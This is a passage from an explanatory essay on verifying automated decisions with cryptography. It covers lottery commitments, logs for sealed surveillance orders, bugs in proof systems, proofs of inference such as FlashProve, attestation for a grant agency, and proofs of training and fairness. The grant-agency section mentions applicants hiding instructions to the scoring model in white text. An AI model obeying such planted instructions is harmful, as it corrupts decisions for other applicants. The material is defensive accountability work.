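They also concede that the department could invent entrants. If an invented entry wins, officials can give its place to someone they favour. At odds of 1 in 150, an official who added 1,500 false entries could expect about ten winners and would increase the number of entries by only about 0.01 percent. Because the department commits to each application's contents before the draw, each false entry would need a name in advance, but an official could enter one friend under many slightly different names.

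Receipts let real entrants complain if their applications are missing from the log, but they don't expose invented entries, for which there is no real applicant to raise a complaint. An auditor could pick entries at random and try to contact the people named in them, but a sample of a few thousand would probably include none of 1,500 false entries among 14.8 million. Kroll and colleagues call it technically nontrivial to prove that a lottery has no extra entries, and refer to methods developed for electronic voting.

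If the department proved the whole redesigned calculation at once, checking a SHA-256 commitment for each of the 2012 lottery's entries would take about 300 billion equations for the hashing alone. Much of this work seems avoidable because the lottery's rule is public. The department could publish the root of a tree containing the sealed entries in a fixed order for each region and country. Once the seed was public, anyone could use it to shuffle the position numbers and see which positions had won, and each entrant could check their own position with a proof of under a kilobyte. Kroll and colleagues reject plain record numbers because officials could assign the winning numbers to friends afterwards, but publishing the root before the draw would prevent that.

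### Secret surveillance and secret laws

Unlike a visa applicant, someone under surveillance isn't supposed to know that anyone is making a decision about them. When a US judge orders a technology company to give investigators a person's data, the judge often seals the order and forbids the company to mention it. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies, covering 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget to unseal old orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for every order.

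In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a public log for sealed court orders. For each order, the judge posts a commitment and the date the seal expires. The agency posts a commitment to its request and proves that the request asks about the account named in the order. The company then posts a commitment to its reply and proves that the reply matches the order. If identifying the order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that its request matches one of up to 1,000 orders without revealing which.

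The log would also let courts publish national totals without disclosing their own figures to one another. Each judge splits a figure into twelve random-looking shares and sends one to each of twelve federal appeals courts. The appeals courts jointly compute the total, and the judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one appeals court protects its shares. Frankle and colleagues tested both parts on computers with 16 processor cores.

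| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Storing a proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments |
| Making a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a match with one named order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 orders | Up to 338 milliseconds |
| Storing the key for making proofs | Hundreds of megabytes |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds, once the shares have arrived |

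These times are short compared with the hours or days that a surveillance request often already takes. More complicated statistics, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders to Google, took tens of minutes to compute in the larger tests. The tests used randomly generated figures for the judges and simulated all the courts on one machine, so they did not show how the system would perform with real networks and busy court staff.

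Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016, accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. With this log, a forged order would have had no matching entry from a judge, so the prosecutor could not have made a valid proof. But an agency and a company that colluded could log nothing. Frankle and colleagues rely on trial judges to ask for the log entries when the data is used as evidence, so this check doesn't cover surveillance that never leads to a trial. The proofs they built show only that accounts match, not that the judge had good grounds for the order.

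Two members of the same group, Goldwasser and Park (2017), had already considered a more extreme case, in which the law itself is secret. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes public records with proofs that hidden actions complied with hidden rules. Officials could not backdate a record and would have to account for any deletion. The scheme could run on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and one version could charge an agency a fee for breaking a rule without revealing what it did. Frankle and colleagues name their working implementations as one difference from this earlier paper, so their timings are a better guide to the likely computing time than anything specific to the secret-law scheme.

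No court or agency appears to have adopted either proposal. MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* presented the surveillance log as a proposal in 2018. The technology seems ready enough for a trial of that log, at least in a few courts. Secret laws are harder to defend, because people who can't read a law can't plan to obey it or campaign to change it, even with perfect proof that officials follow it.

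### When the proof itself is wrong

These guarantees hold only if the equations describe the rule correctly and the proof system is sound. A mistake in either can let a decision-maker prove a false claim.

Suppose a programmer writing the lender's rule forgets the eight equations that force each binary digit to be 0 or 1. An applicant with the same income and no missed payments scores 126 and should get the loan. To prove a refusal, the lender needs digits that add up to 100 − 1 − 126 = −27. It can set *b*₀ to −27 and the other digits to 0, and the verifier will accept. Ordinary testing would probably miss this error, because every correct calculation still produces a valid proof. To catch it, a tester must also try to prove false results.

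Mistakes in a proof system can affect everyone who uses it. In 2018 the cryptographer Ariel Gabizon found one in the system behind Zcash, a digital currency that hides the details of payments. The 2014 paper describing the system included values in the public setup that should have stayed secret, and an attacker could have used them to forge proofs and create counterfeit money. The company behind Zcash fixed the problem in October 2018 and announced it in February 2019. In August 2018, while the flaw was still secret, Frankle and colleagues had recommended the construction from the same paper. Software that left out the extra values was safe, but few readers could have known that leaving them out mattered.

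One safeguard is to publish the equations and the verifier's program so that outsiders can search them for mistakes. This doesn't expose a secret rule if the rule enters the equations only as hidden data. Another safeguard is to have separate teams write verifiers from the same specification, and to accept a proof only if all the verifiers accept it. This catches programming errors made by one team, but not a flaw in the specification, which every team would reproduce.

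An engineer could go further with a machine-checked proof that every possible solution to the lender's equations corresponds to a correct run of the scoring rule. The proof would fail if the equations left the binary digits unconstrained. Cryptographers can also use a computer to check the mathematical argument that a proof system is sound, as the company Succinct did for some of its own work with Claude. Users also need to confirm that they are running the verifier that was checked, for example by comparing its hash with a signed value.

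An auditor who can open commitments has a simpler check that doesn't depend on the proof system. The auditor can pick decisions at random, open A, B and C for each, and rerun the rule. If one decision in a hundred were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false decision about 95 percent of the time.

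## Proving which learned model gave an answer

The lender's scoring rule took 13 equations, and an auditor could rerun it with a pocket calculator. Many decision rules are now learned models, which consist mostly of weights, the numbers that training produces. In principle the three commitments still work. The decision-maker registers a commitment to the weights, seals the input and output of each case, and adds a proof of inference, which shows that those weights turned that input into that output. (Inference is the field's word for running a trained model.)

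An agency often rents its model from a company, so it may need this evidence as much as the public does. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) points out that the company could send some requests to a cheaper model, or an intruder could alter the replies on the company's server, and the text would still read well. Outside evaluators similarly can't confirm that the public gets the model they tested.

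### Why learned models strain the scheme

Llama 4 Maverick, an open language model from Meta, has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). If each of those weights takes one multiplication and one addition, processing 1,024 tokens takes about 35 trillion operations, and a proof has to account for all of them.

Rounding makes it hard even to repeat a run. Computers keep only a few significant digits of most numbers in a model, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then the total rounds to 101. Different chips split long sums in different ways. The order may also change between runs on the same chip, because servers process many users' requests together and the number of requests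 in the group can affect the order of addition.

A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that language models often give varying answers even when the operator has turned off random sampling. Large providers also use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on four chip families, each with its own software, according to a company video transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison. An auditor who reruns a case and gets a different answer therefore can't conclude that anyone cheated.

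Usually, though, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model would approve an application 30 percent of the time, an official who asks five times has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one approval, even though every answer came from the registered model. The remedies are to make the software always take the most probable token, or to fix the random seed before anyone sees an answer, as in a lottery.

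Providers often revise their models, and each new version needs its own registered commitment. A model that keeps learning between decisions has no stable version to register.

### What publishing X's code pinned down

X's recommendation system, which chooses the posts that users see, has this problem. In March 2023 the company, then called Twitter, published much of the system's source code, showing how it gathered and ranked candidate posts. A neural network with about 48 million weights estimated how likely a user was to like, answer or report each post, and a formula combined the estimates. A like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to values the company gave that April. Publication therefore established the system's structure and what it rewarded at one date.

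The company withheld the trained weights and the training data, citing safety and privacy. It also trained the network continuously on new activity, so even a full copy would soon have been out of date. Nothing proved that the company's servers ran the published code, so a user with a strange feed couldn't tell whether that code, an altered version or a manual override had produced it. In January 2026 X published the code of a successor, in which a model adapted from the Grok language model does most of the ranking.

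If X had published a dated commitment to each version of the weights, logged which version ranked each feed and kept the old weights, a court could later have established which version ranked a disputed feed. At four bytes per weight, one copy of the 2023 ranking network is less than 200 megabytes, so a year of daily copies would take about 70 gigabytes.

### Four kinds of evidence

A commitment fixes the model, but someone still has to show that the decision-maker used it. The table compares four ways to do that.

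| Method | What it shows | Whom the overseer must trust | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | The committed weights produced this output from this input | Nobody who ran the model, but the proof system and the checking software must be sound | About 70 to 95 times ordinary inference for each answer proved | Research prototypes; usable speeds on large models since 2026 |
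| Attestation | A secure chip started the registered model and software and signed this output | The chip maker, its firmware, the service that checks signatures, and whoever guards the machine | Some slowdown, depending on the workload | Commercial cloud services |
| Recomputation | A second run of the committed model gives the same output, or one close enough | The second party, who needs the weights and the inputs | About one ordinary run for each answer checked, plus secure premises if the model is secret | Practical for open models; designs for parties who distrust each other are at an early stage |
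| Trusted inspection | An inspector vouches that this model gave this output | The inspector, completely | The inspector's time and a digital signature | The signing technology is routine |

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing AI models in use and found that fifteen rely on technology a major provider already has in production. Those fifteen are ready to use only if the organisation deploying the model cooperates, and Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state deployer. Both limits are a problem for procedural regularity, because the deployer is the party under examination and is often a government. The ratings are one author's, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed on five.

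### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a free prototype that makes proofs of inference for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) has eight authors from the company and several partners, including EPFL and MIT. The team tested FlashProve on Maverick.

The provider first commits to the weights. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Each client downloads 6.5 megabytes for it. The provider can then answer requests as usual and make the proofs later. The client checks a proof on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights.

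Proving an answer after it is written saves time because the prover already has all the tokens and can work on them together. The model has to write them one at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. The prover also does work only for the 17 billion weights that Maverick uses per token, and it loads the weights into the graphics chip about one layer at a time. A single Nvidia H100, a chip common in data centres, is therefore enough, with 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

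Grouping requests also helps. Razzaq reports 17 tokens a second for a single request and 111 in total for a batch of 24. A full request of 1,024 tokens takes about a minute by itself. In a batch of 24, it uses just over nine seconds of the chip's time, though the whole batch takes nearly four minutes. A batch of 64 was slightly faster but unreliable on a card with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The proof for one such request is 18.78 megabytes, while the text is perhaps four kilobytes. FlashProve builds its proofs from hash functions, which should withstand quantum computers, but proofs of this family tend to be long. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so a client with many proofs can check them faster by giving each thread its own proof, if memory allows.

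The overhead depends on the baseline. The team used vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running Maverick on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as inference across all the runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested, where vLLM was presumably most efficient.

Such proofs were far slower until recently. Researchers began with small image-recognition networks, and in 2024 a system called zkLLM needed about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights. As late as February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) still estimated in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that cryptographic proofs took thousands of times as much computation as plain inference. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only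 earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster per token, though the two teams may not have used the same hardware. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) credits several groups with making proofs faster over the past two years.

Claude helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team stated and proved the main security guarantees in Lean. The team also wrote two verifiers, a fast one for daily use and a slow one in Lean as a reference, and they agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

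The team did not formally verify the prover, so a bug in it might leak information about the weights. Such a bug would not endanger soundness, because a correct verifier rejects false claims however the prover produced them. The risk therefore falls mainly on the provider.

### What one FlashProve proof leaves out

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 English words, which is enough for a short form and a brief answer but not for a medical file or a grant proposal. Another system, Attestable, handles longer texts. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives Attestable's August 2026 figures for Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion weights. On one H100, Attestable proved 53 tokens a second on a text of about 16,000 tokens, and its proofs took well under a second to check. Its developers call these alpha results, and the limit is still a sixteenth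 of what Gemma can handle.

The proof also applies to only one exact numerical version of the model. Proof systems generally calculate with whole numbers, so their designers replace a model's floating-point arithmetic with integers. Anthropic's team ran its proofs on a public version of Maverick that stores most weights in four bits each, while the ordinary server in the speed comparison used an eight-bit format. The two versions will sometimes choose different tokens. If a provider registers one and serves the other, it may be unable to prove an answer it gave honestly, so it has to serve the version it registered, and evaluators have to test that same version.

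Anyone relying on a proof also needs to know how the software picked each token. If it always takes the most probable token, the verifier can require that every token meet that test. If it picks at random, the proof must also cover the random seed and how the software used it to pick tokens. Otherwise the proof shows only that the registered model could have written the text, and a model that picks at random could write almost anything. The registered rule should therefore include the decoding method (the procedure for turning probabilities into text) and specify where the seed comes from.

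A model's reply is seldom the whole decision. Other software writes the prompt, looks up documents, filters the reply and turns it into an approval or a refusal. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computational integrity (a program produced the output from the input) from data integrity (the input came from the stated source). A proof of inference establishes computational integrity for one run of the model, so an agency that put the wrong applicant's file in the prompt would still get a valid proof. The applicant could catch the mistake by opening the sealed input, as in the lender's case.

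### Proving one decision in a hundred

Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year, each using the full 1,024 tokens. It could prove them all, or only a random 1 percent. The table assumes batches of 24 and a rent of $3 an hour for the proving machine.

| | Every decision | Random 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing, compared with answering alone | 71 to 96 times | 1.7 to 1.95 times |
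| H100 time for proofs | 107 days | 26 hours |
| Rent | About $7,700 | About $77 |
| Storage for proofs | 18.8 terabytes | 188 gigabytes |
| Checking on one processor thread | 243 days | 58 hours |

A company that serves chatbots to millions of people could not afford a 95-fold overhead. But an agency deciding on visas or benefits would pay less than one cent per decision for a proof, far less than an appeal costs. When decisions are consequential and short enough to fit, I expect the main obstacles to be software and storage rather than computing cost.

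An overseer can catch a provider that swaps models on a large scale by checking only a random sample of its decisions. If the provider substitutes another model in *k* decisions, and the overseer independently checks each decision with probability 1 percent, the chance of checking at least one substituted decision is 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

| Substituted decisions | Share of 10,000 decisions | Share of a million decisions | Chance of detection |
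|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 63.4% |
| 300 | 3% | 0.03% | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 99.996% |

A company that sends a tenth of its traffic to a cheaper model to save money will almost certainly get caught, but an official who uses a different model once, to help a friend or harm an enemy, has a 99 percent chance of escaping detection. People affected by a decision should therefore have the right to demand a proof for their own case. FlashProve generates its proofs after the model has answered, so the provider could supply one on request if it kept the input, the output and any seed.

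As with Colorado's ballots, the provider has to seal every input and output before a public random value selects the cases to prove. The overseer also has to count a missing proof as a failure, because a provider that substituted a model can't make a false proof and will instead report that the machine crashed.

### Attestation in a grant agency

Attestation relies on a secure area of a processor that isolates a running program and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter it. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies this to a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. If applicants knew the model and scoring criteria, they could write for the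 model, so the agency keeps both secret. The design works as follows:

1. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest with hashes of the approved model, scoring criteria, prompt and software, and enters it in a public log.
2. The agency hashes each proposal as submitted, removes invisible content, and hashes the cleaned text. Applicants might otherwise hide instructions to the model, for example in white letters on a white page. The agency keeps a record of anything suspicious.
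3. The chip loads the evaluation system and signs a hash of it. The signature also covers a fresh number from the verifier, so the agency can't reuse an old one.
4. An independent verifier compares the result with the manifest.
5. The model scores the proposal in the protected memory. A key created there signs a bundle that links the submitted file, the cleaned text, the model, the criteria, the time and the scores.
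6. The bundle goes into a tamper-evident log, and a human panel reads the scores and makes the decision.

If an applicant appeals, an auditor can confirm that the approved system scored the submitted proposal and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. Bicakci adds that a biased model or a poor set of criteria would pass all these checks.

The cleaning in step 2 happens outside the secure area, so an auditor has to repeat it on the original file to check that the agency removed nothing important. The signed bundle also contains no seed or count of attempts. Unless the registered settings make the scores repeatable, an agency could evaluate a proposal five times and log the result it liked. Numbering the runs inside the secure area and logging each one before it starts would prevent this. Bicakci does identify another conflict of interest and recommends that an independent body keep the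 manifest, because an agency that maintains its own decides what counts as the approved system.

Everything else depends on the hardware. The overseer has to trust the chip maker to protect its signing keys, the firmware to isolate the program, and the verification service to check signatures properly. Bicakci warns that a state with detailed knowledge of a chip might forge attestations that ordinary attackers could not. Physical security also matters because, as noze notes, vendors' guarantees generally exclude sophisticated physical attacks. A decision-maker that rents a cloud server may never have physical access to the machine, but if an agency keeps the machine on its own premises, the public has to trust the agency's physical security.

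Bicakci did not measure how much the secure area would slow the system down, but such services are already sold, including one from Microsoft for language models. In April 2026, Bicakci called zero-knowledge proofs computationally prohibitive for models of this size. FlashProve has made that judgement out of date on speed, but a research proposal would still far exceed its 1,024 tokens, so attestation remains the practical choice for this agency.

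### Running the model again

A second party with the weights can check an answer by repeating the calculation. It can feed in the finished text and check in one pass whether each token was the one the model would have picked, without generating the answer again. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, and checking 1 percent of decisions adds at most about 1 percent to the computing.

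Rounding complicates the comparison because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The checker can allow small differences, but a provider might then serve a slightly cheaper version of the model whose outputs usually stay within the allowance. Alternatively, both parties can run software that fixes the order of every addition. Developers who use such software for training report only a small loss of speed, but a provider with four chip families would have to make all four produce identical results or register a separate version for each.

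The second party also sees the weights and the applicants' data, so it might leak them, just as the go-between might. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking in facilities with no outside network connection. Devices on the provider's network would record evidence and commit to it, and the facility would rerun a random sample. The plan keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an option in case they mature enough to be the better choice.

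*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only parts of each run. The provider records the intermediate values of the calculation in a Merkle tree, and the checker asks the provider to open entries along randomly chosen paths. In tests on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, the method sharply reduced the proving time, which had been on the order of minutes. The guarantee is weaker, though, because a random path can miss the place where someone cheated.

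Trusted inspection is the least technically demanding approach. The blog post *verifiable ai inference* (2026) suggests that an AI provider or an independent auditor run the model and sign a certificate with the model's name and version, hashes of the input and output, and the time. Its author accepts that this proves nothing about the calculation and compares it to trusting a certificate authority on the web. That trust can be misplaced, as the failures at DigiNotar and Symantec showed. A provider's signature on its own output commits it to one account of what it ran, which is useful in court, but an independent inspector gives much better evidence.

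If an agency uses an open model, recomputation by an auditor seems the best option, because the weights are public and anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the check. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra computation mainly when the weights must stay secret and the overseer can't rely on a chip maker's assurance.

### Proving how a model was trained

All four methods identify the model but don't show where it came from. A lender could write the weights by hand to exclude certain people, then claim that the model was trained on past loan records. A proof of training would expose this, because it shows that a committed model was produced by running a stated procedure on committed data.

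*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) provides a zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, a method that banks often use for tasks such as detecting fraud. XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Each tree sorts cases using tests such as whether income is above a threshold. Repeating the training inside a zero-knowledge proof would take a great deal of computation, so ZKBoost checks the finished trees instead. It runs every training record through each tree, adds up the results from the bottom of the tree to the top, and confirms that each test was the best available. It can check many trees at the same time.

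Standard XGBoost uses floating-point numbers, so two computers can train slightly different models from the same data, and a verifier has no single correct result to check against. Melissaris and colleagues wrote a version that uses fixed-point numbers, which keep a set number of digits after the point. On three public datasets, including one on credit defaults, its accuracy was within 1 percent of the standard version's.

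ZKBoost also reports that a dishonest provider could make a false model look valid by deliberately causing an overflow, because the arithmetic in proof systems wraps around like a clock once a number gets too large. ZKBoost prevents this by checking that values stay within range. The prover and verifier carry out the proof together, so it convinces the auditor who takes part rather than the general public.

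Neural networks are much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a modest image-recognition network. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 104 days, and large language models are vastly bigger. So in zkLLMPoT, the developer instead commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Despite its name, which stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, zkLLMPoT doesn't show how the model was trained or on what data.

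Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately. Proving them took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. A complete proof could take longer, because those times include only the operations they measured.

Even a full proof of training doesn't show where the data came from. A lender that wants to refuse people from one district could invent a few thousand defaults there, commit to the altered records and train on them honestly. The proof would be valid even though the model had learned the prejudice from the invented defaults. To prevent this, a credit bureau could sign its records, and the lender could prove that every training record carries a valid signature. The lender could still leave out customers from that district who repaid their loans, unless the bureau also published a commitment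 to the complete set of records and the lender proved that it had used them all.

A lender could also train a hundred models on the same genuine data, with different seeds and settings, and register the one whose errors suit it best. Each model would have a valid proof of training. If this choice matters, the lender should first commit to the data and settings, then take the seed from a public randomness beacon.

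## Certifying how a learned model behaves

A lender can train a model on genuine data, register it and prove every answer it gives, and still refuse the wrong people. A court can ask why somebody chose each condition in a written rule, but Kroll and colleagues concede that nobody directly chooses the conditions of a learned rule. Designers choose the data and the training method, and the rule follows from those, so there is no intended rule to verify the learned one against. Policymakers therefore have to decide which property the model should have, such as a minimum accuracy or a maximum difference between two groups, before the decision-maker can prove that the model has it.

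A model can learn a fault that nobody intended. Kroll and colleagues describe a program, trained on records of past stops, that tells police whom to stop and search. In New York from 2004 to 2012, 83 percent of the people police stopped were black or Hispanic, while those groups made up 52 percent of residents. A model trained on such records may send police back to the same groups. Removing race from the inputs doesn't solve this if postal codes are a proxy for race, as job tenure can be for gender. Kroll and colleagues add that letting a model consider a protected characteristic can sometimes make its results fairer, so somebody has to measure the results as well as check the inputs.

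### One decision, a test set, or every future case

A decision-maker can prove the most about a single decision. A proof of inference shows that the registered model gave a particular answer, and other proofs can add facts about that answer. FairProof gives each person a certificate with a proven radius, and anyone whose details differ from theirs by less than that radius would have received the same decision. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that FairProof needed several minutes for a network with only 130 weights.

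Some decisions start to look wrong only much later. For these cases, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, designed receipts that tie an answer to the model and training data behind it. With a receipt, the person affected can demand an audit long afterwards and know that nobody has substituted other data. Lycklama and colleagues argue that checks before deployment can't replace these audits, because such checks cover only problems that somebody already knew to look for.

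A decision-maker can also prove a model's score on a fixed list of test cases. The proof covers the model's answer to each case and the final count. The score is exact, but it applies only to the cases on the list.

A claim about a model's future decisions needs an assumption, because no calculation can cover cases that don't exist yet. The usual assumption is that future cases will come from the same population as a random sample of test cases. Statistical methods can then bound how far the model's true error rate is likely to be from its error rate on the sample.

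### A fair-lending test on a secret model

US banks validate their models under Federal Reserve guidance called SR 11-7. They usually send reports to examiners, and sometimes also the model itself and customers' records. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, propose sending zero-knowledge proofs of the test results instead.

A small model trained on public records of US mortgage applications from 2022 approves or refuses a mortgage based on four inputs: income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio, and loan-to-property-value ratio. A proof certifies the model's demographic-parity gap, the difference between the approval rates of white and nonwhite applicants, on 32,768 applications not used in training.

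A single calculation over that many rows overflowed, so they split the applications into 32 batches of 1,024. Each batch took about four seconds to prove. Its proof shows that the published numbers of applicants and approvals in each group are correct, and anyone can add up these counts across batches. The proofs total 24.8 megabytes and took less than two seconds to check. The proved gap was 6.24 percentage points, compared with 6.53 for all 102,477 applications held back from training.

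One batch failed to finish at first because it contained a loan-to-value ratio about 2,900 standard deviations from the average, probably a placeholder code left in the data. Uddin and colleagues capped extreme values throughout the data, which fixed the problem but also changed the model's true gap from 9.1 points to 6.5. That cleaning rule changed the result far more than any error in the proofs did, so a bank should have to register the rule along with the model before the test.

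The formula needs checking too. Uddin and colleagues also proved the value of a calibration error, which is meant to measure how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. It was very high, at 0.33. Their formula groups applications by predicted probability and compares the share of correct predictions in each group with the group's average probability. If that probability is the probability of approval, the formula penalises good predictions. Among applicants with a 10 percent chance of approval, a perfectly calibrated model that predicts refusal is right 90 percent of the time, and the formula counts the 80-point difference as error. All 32 proofs were valid, but they can't show whether the formula measures calibration.

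Parts of the design have not been implemented. The test cases came from a fixed published string instead of a randomness beacon, and nothing would have stopped a bank from removing awkward applications beforehand. The proof software also rejected an XGBoost model.

### A bound that needs no test cases

Zhang and colleagues avoid test cases altogether. Their system, FairZK, calculates a limit on the gap from the model's secret weights and two sets of public statistics. One gives the difference δ between the groups' averages for each input, and the other gives the furthest distance Δ that anyone can be from their own group's average. For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, the limit is

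gap ≤ ¼ |*w* · δ| + ½ (|*w*| · Δ),

where *w* stands for the weights and the dot means multiplying input by input and adding up.

Suppose a model has one input with a weight of 1, the groups' averages differ by 0.2, and nobody is more than 3 from their group's average. The first term is 0.05, or 5 percentage points, which would be informative on its own. The second is 1.5, because it allows for the worst possible spread of people within each group. The total is 1.55, but the gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limit excludes no possible gap.

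In the experiments, the limits were also far larger than the true gaps. They ranged from 1.17 to 11.74 for logistic regression and from about 10 to over 2,000 for neural networks, though no true gap was larger than 0.25. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the limit as a score for comparing models. A regulator could adjust the score for the size of the network, or compare it with scores from public models with the same structure. The comparison can be crude even between networks of the same structure. In one such pair, the true gap fell from 9.5 points to 0.7, while the limit fell only from 57.0 to 54.8.

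FairZK is fast, though. It produced a proof for a network with 47 million weights in 343 seconds on one core of a MacBook Air. The proof was about 1.2 gigabytes and took 16 seconds to check. For a slightly smaller network, a rival method called OATH, which proves the model's answers to 7,600 test cases, would take an estimated 115 days. But OATH's result would be an actual measurement, which would be much more useful to a regulator than FairZK's limit of 57.

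### Fix the model, then choose the test

A certified score on test cases can be misleading if the provider knew those cases before it settled on a model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a model can have a certified accuracy above 99 percent on the audit data and score below 30 percent on new cases from the same population. The cryptography in such an audit works correctly, and the certified score is the model's true score on the audit data.

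Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly exposed. Three are exposed as designed, and the other three are exposed if the auditor uses a public dataset, an option their designers suggested. Even the remaining three schemes prove results only for the cases they check.

The remedy is mainly a matter of order:

1. The provider commits to the finished model.
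2. The auditor draws test cases at random from the population that the model will serve, and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves how the committed model scores on those cases.

Because the test cases are now fresh, nobody could have fitted the model to them, and its score is a fair estimate of how it will do on other cases from the same population. Luck and colleagues prove that this procedure is secure with any sound proof system and commitment scheme, so several of the exposed schemes need only a change of procedure. One of the nine already used the right order, and it also makes the provider pay a deposit, which the provider loses if it can't prove the accuracy it claimed.

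The auditor can use each set of cases only once, because the provider has seen them by the end of the audit and could fit its next model to them. Regular audits therefore need new cases each time. For example, a lender could commit to its model on 1 March, and the auditor could use a beacon value to pick from April's applications. To stop a bank from leaving applications out of the pool, Uddin and colleagues suggest that it commit to all of them when it files its mandatory mortgage reports, before anyone knows the random value.

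A lender can measure its approval rates immediately, but to measure accuracy it needs to know who would repay. It may take years to find out which borrowers did, and the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

A provider that fails can also adjust its model and apply again. If a bad model has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, a provider that makes 14 attempts, each tested on fresh data, has a better than even chance of passing at least once. The auditor should log every attempt and make the chance of a wrong pass much smaller than 5 percent.

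### How many fresh cases an auditor needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is sufficient whatever the true rate is. If an auditor tests *n* independent cases, the probability that the observed rate differs from the true rate by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2*n*ε²).

For 95 percent confidence, the auditor sets this equal to 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(40)/(2ε²). With a margin of 2 percentage points, ε is 0.02 and *n* is 4,612. The same sample size works for a city or a country because *n* doesn't depend on the size of the population.

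Estimating a gap between two groups takes more cases because both estimated rates can be off. The simplest method estimates each rate within 1 point, so that the gap is off by at most 2, and allows each estimate a 2.5 percent chance of failure. This requires *n* = ln(80)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 22,000 cases per group. Applying the inequality directly to the difference between the two rates reduces this to about 9,200.

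| Margin at 95 percent confidence | One rate | Gap, each rate estimated separately (per group) | Gap, estimated directly (per group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 | 3,506 | 1,476 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 21,911 | 9,223 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 87,641 | 36,889 |

A simple random sample must be larger when one of the groups is small. In the mortgage data, 18.8 percent of applicants were nonwhite, so the sample would need about 117,000 applications to include 22,000 from nonwhite applicants. An auditor can avoid the larger sample by sampling each group separately.

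The auditor also has to allow for the margin when setting the pass mark. In an example with figures from Luck and colleagues, the auditor tests 10,000 cases, wants an error rate of at most 5 percent, and passes the model if its observed error is at most 7 percent. Failing a model that meets the 5 percent target and passing one with a true error above 9 percent then each have a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. A model with a true error between 5 and 9 percent may pass or fail.

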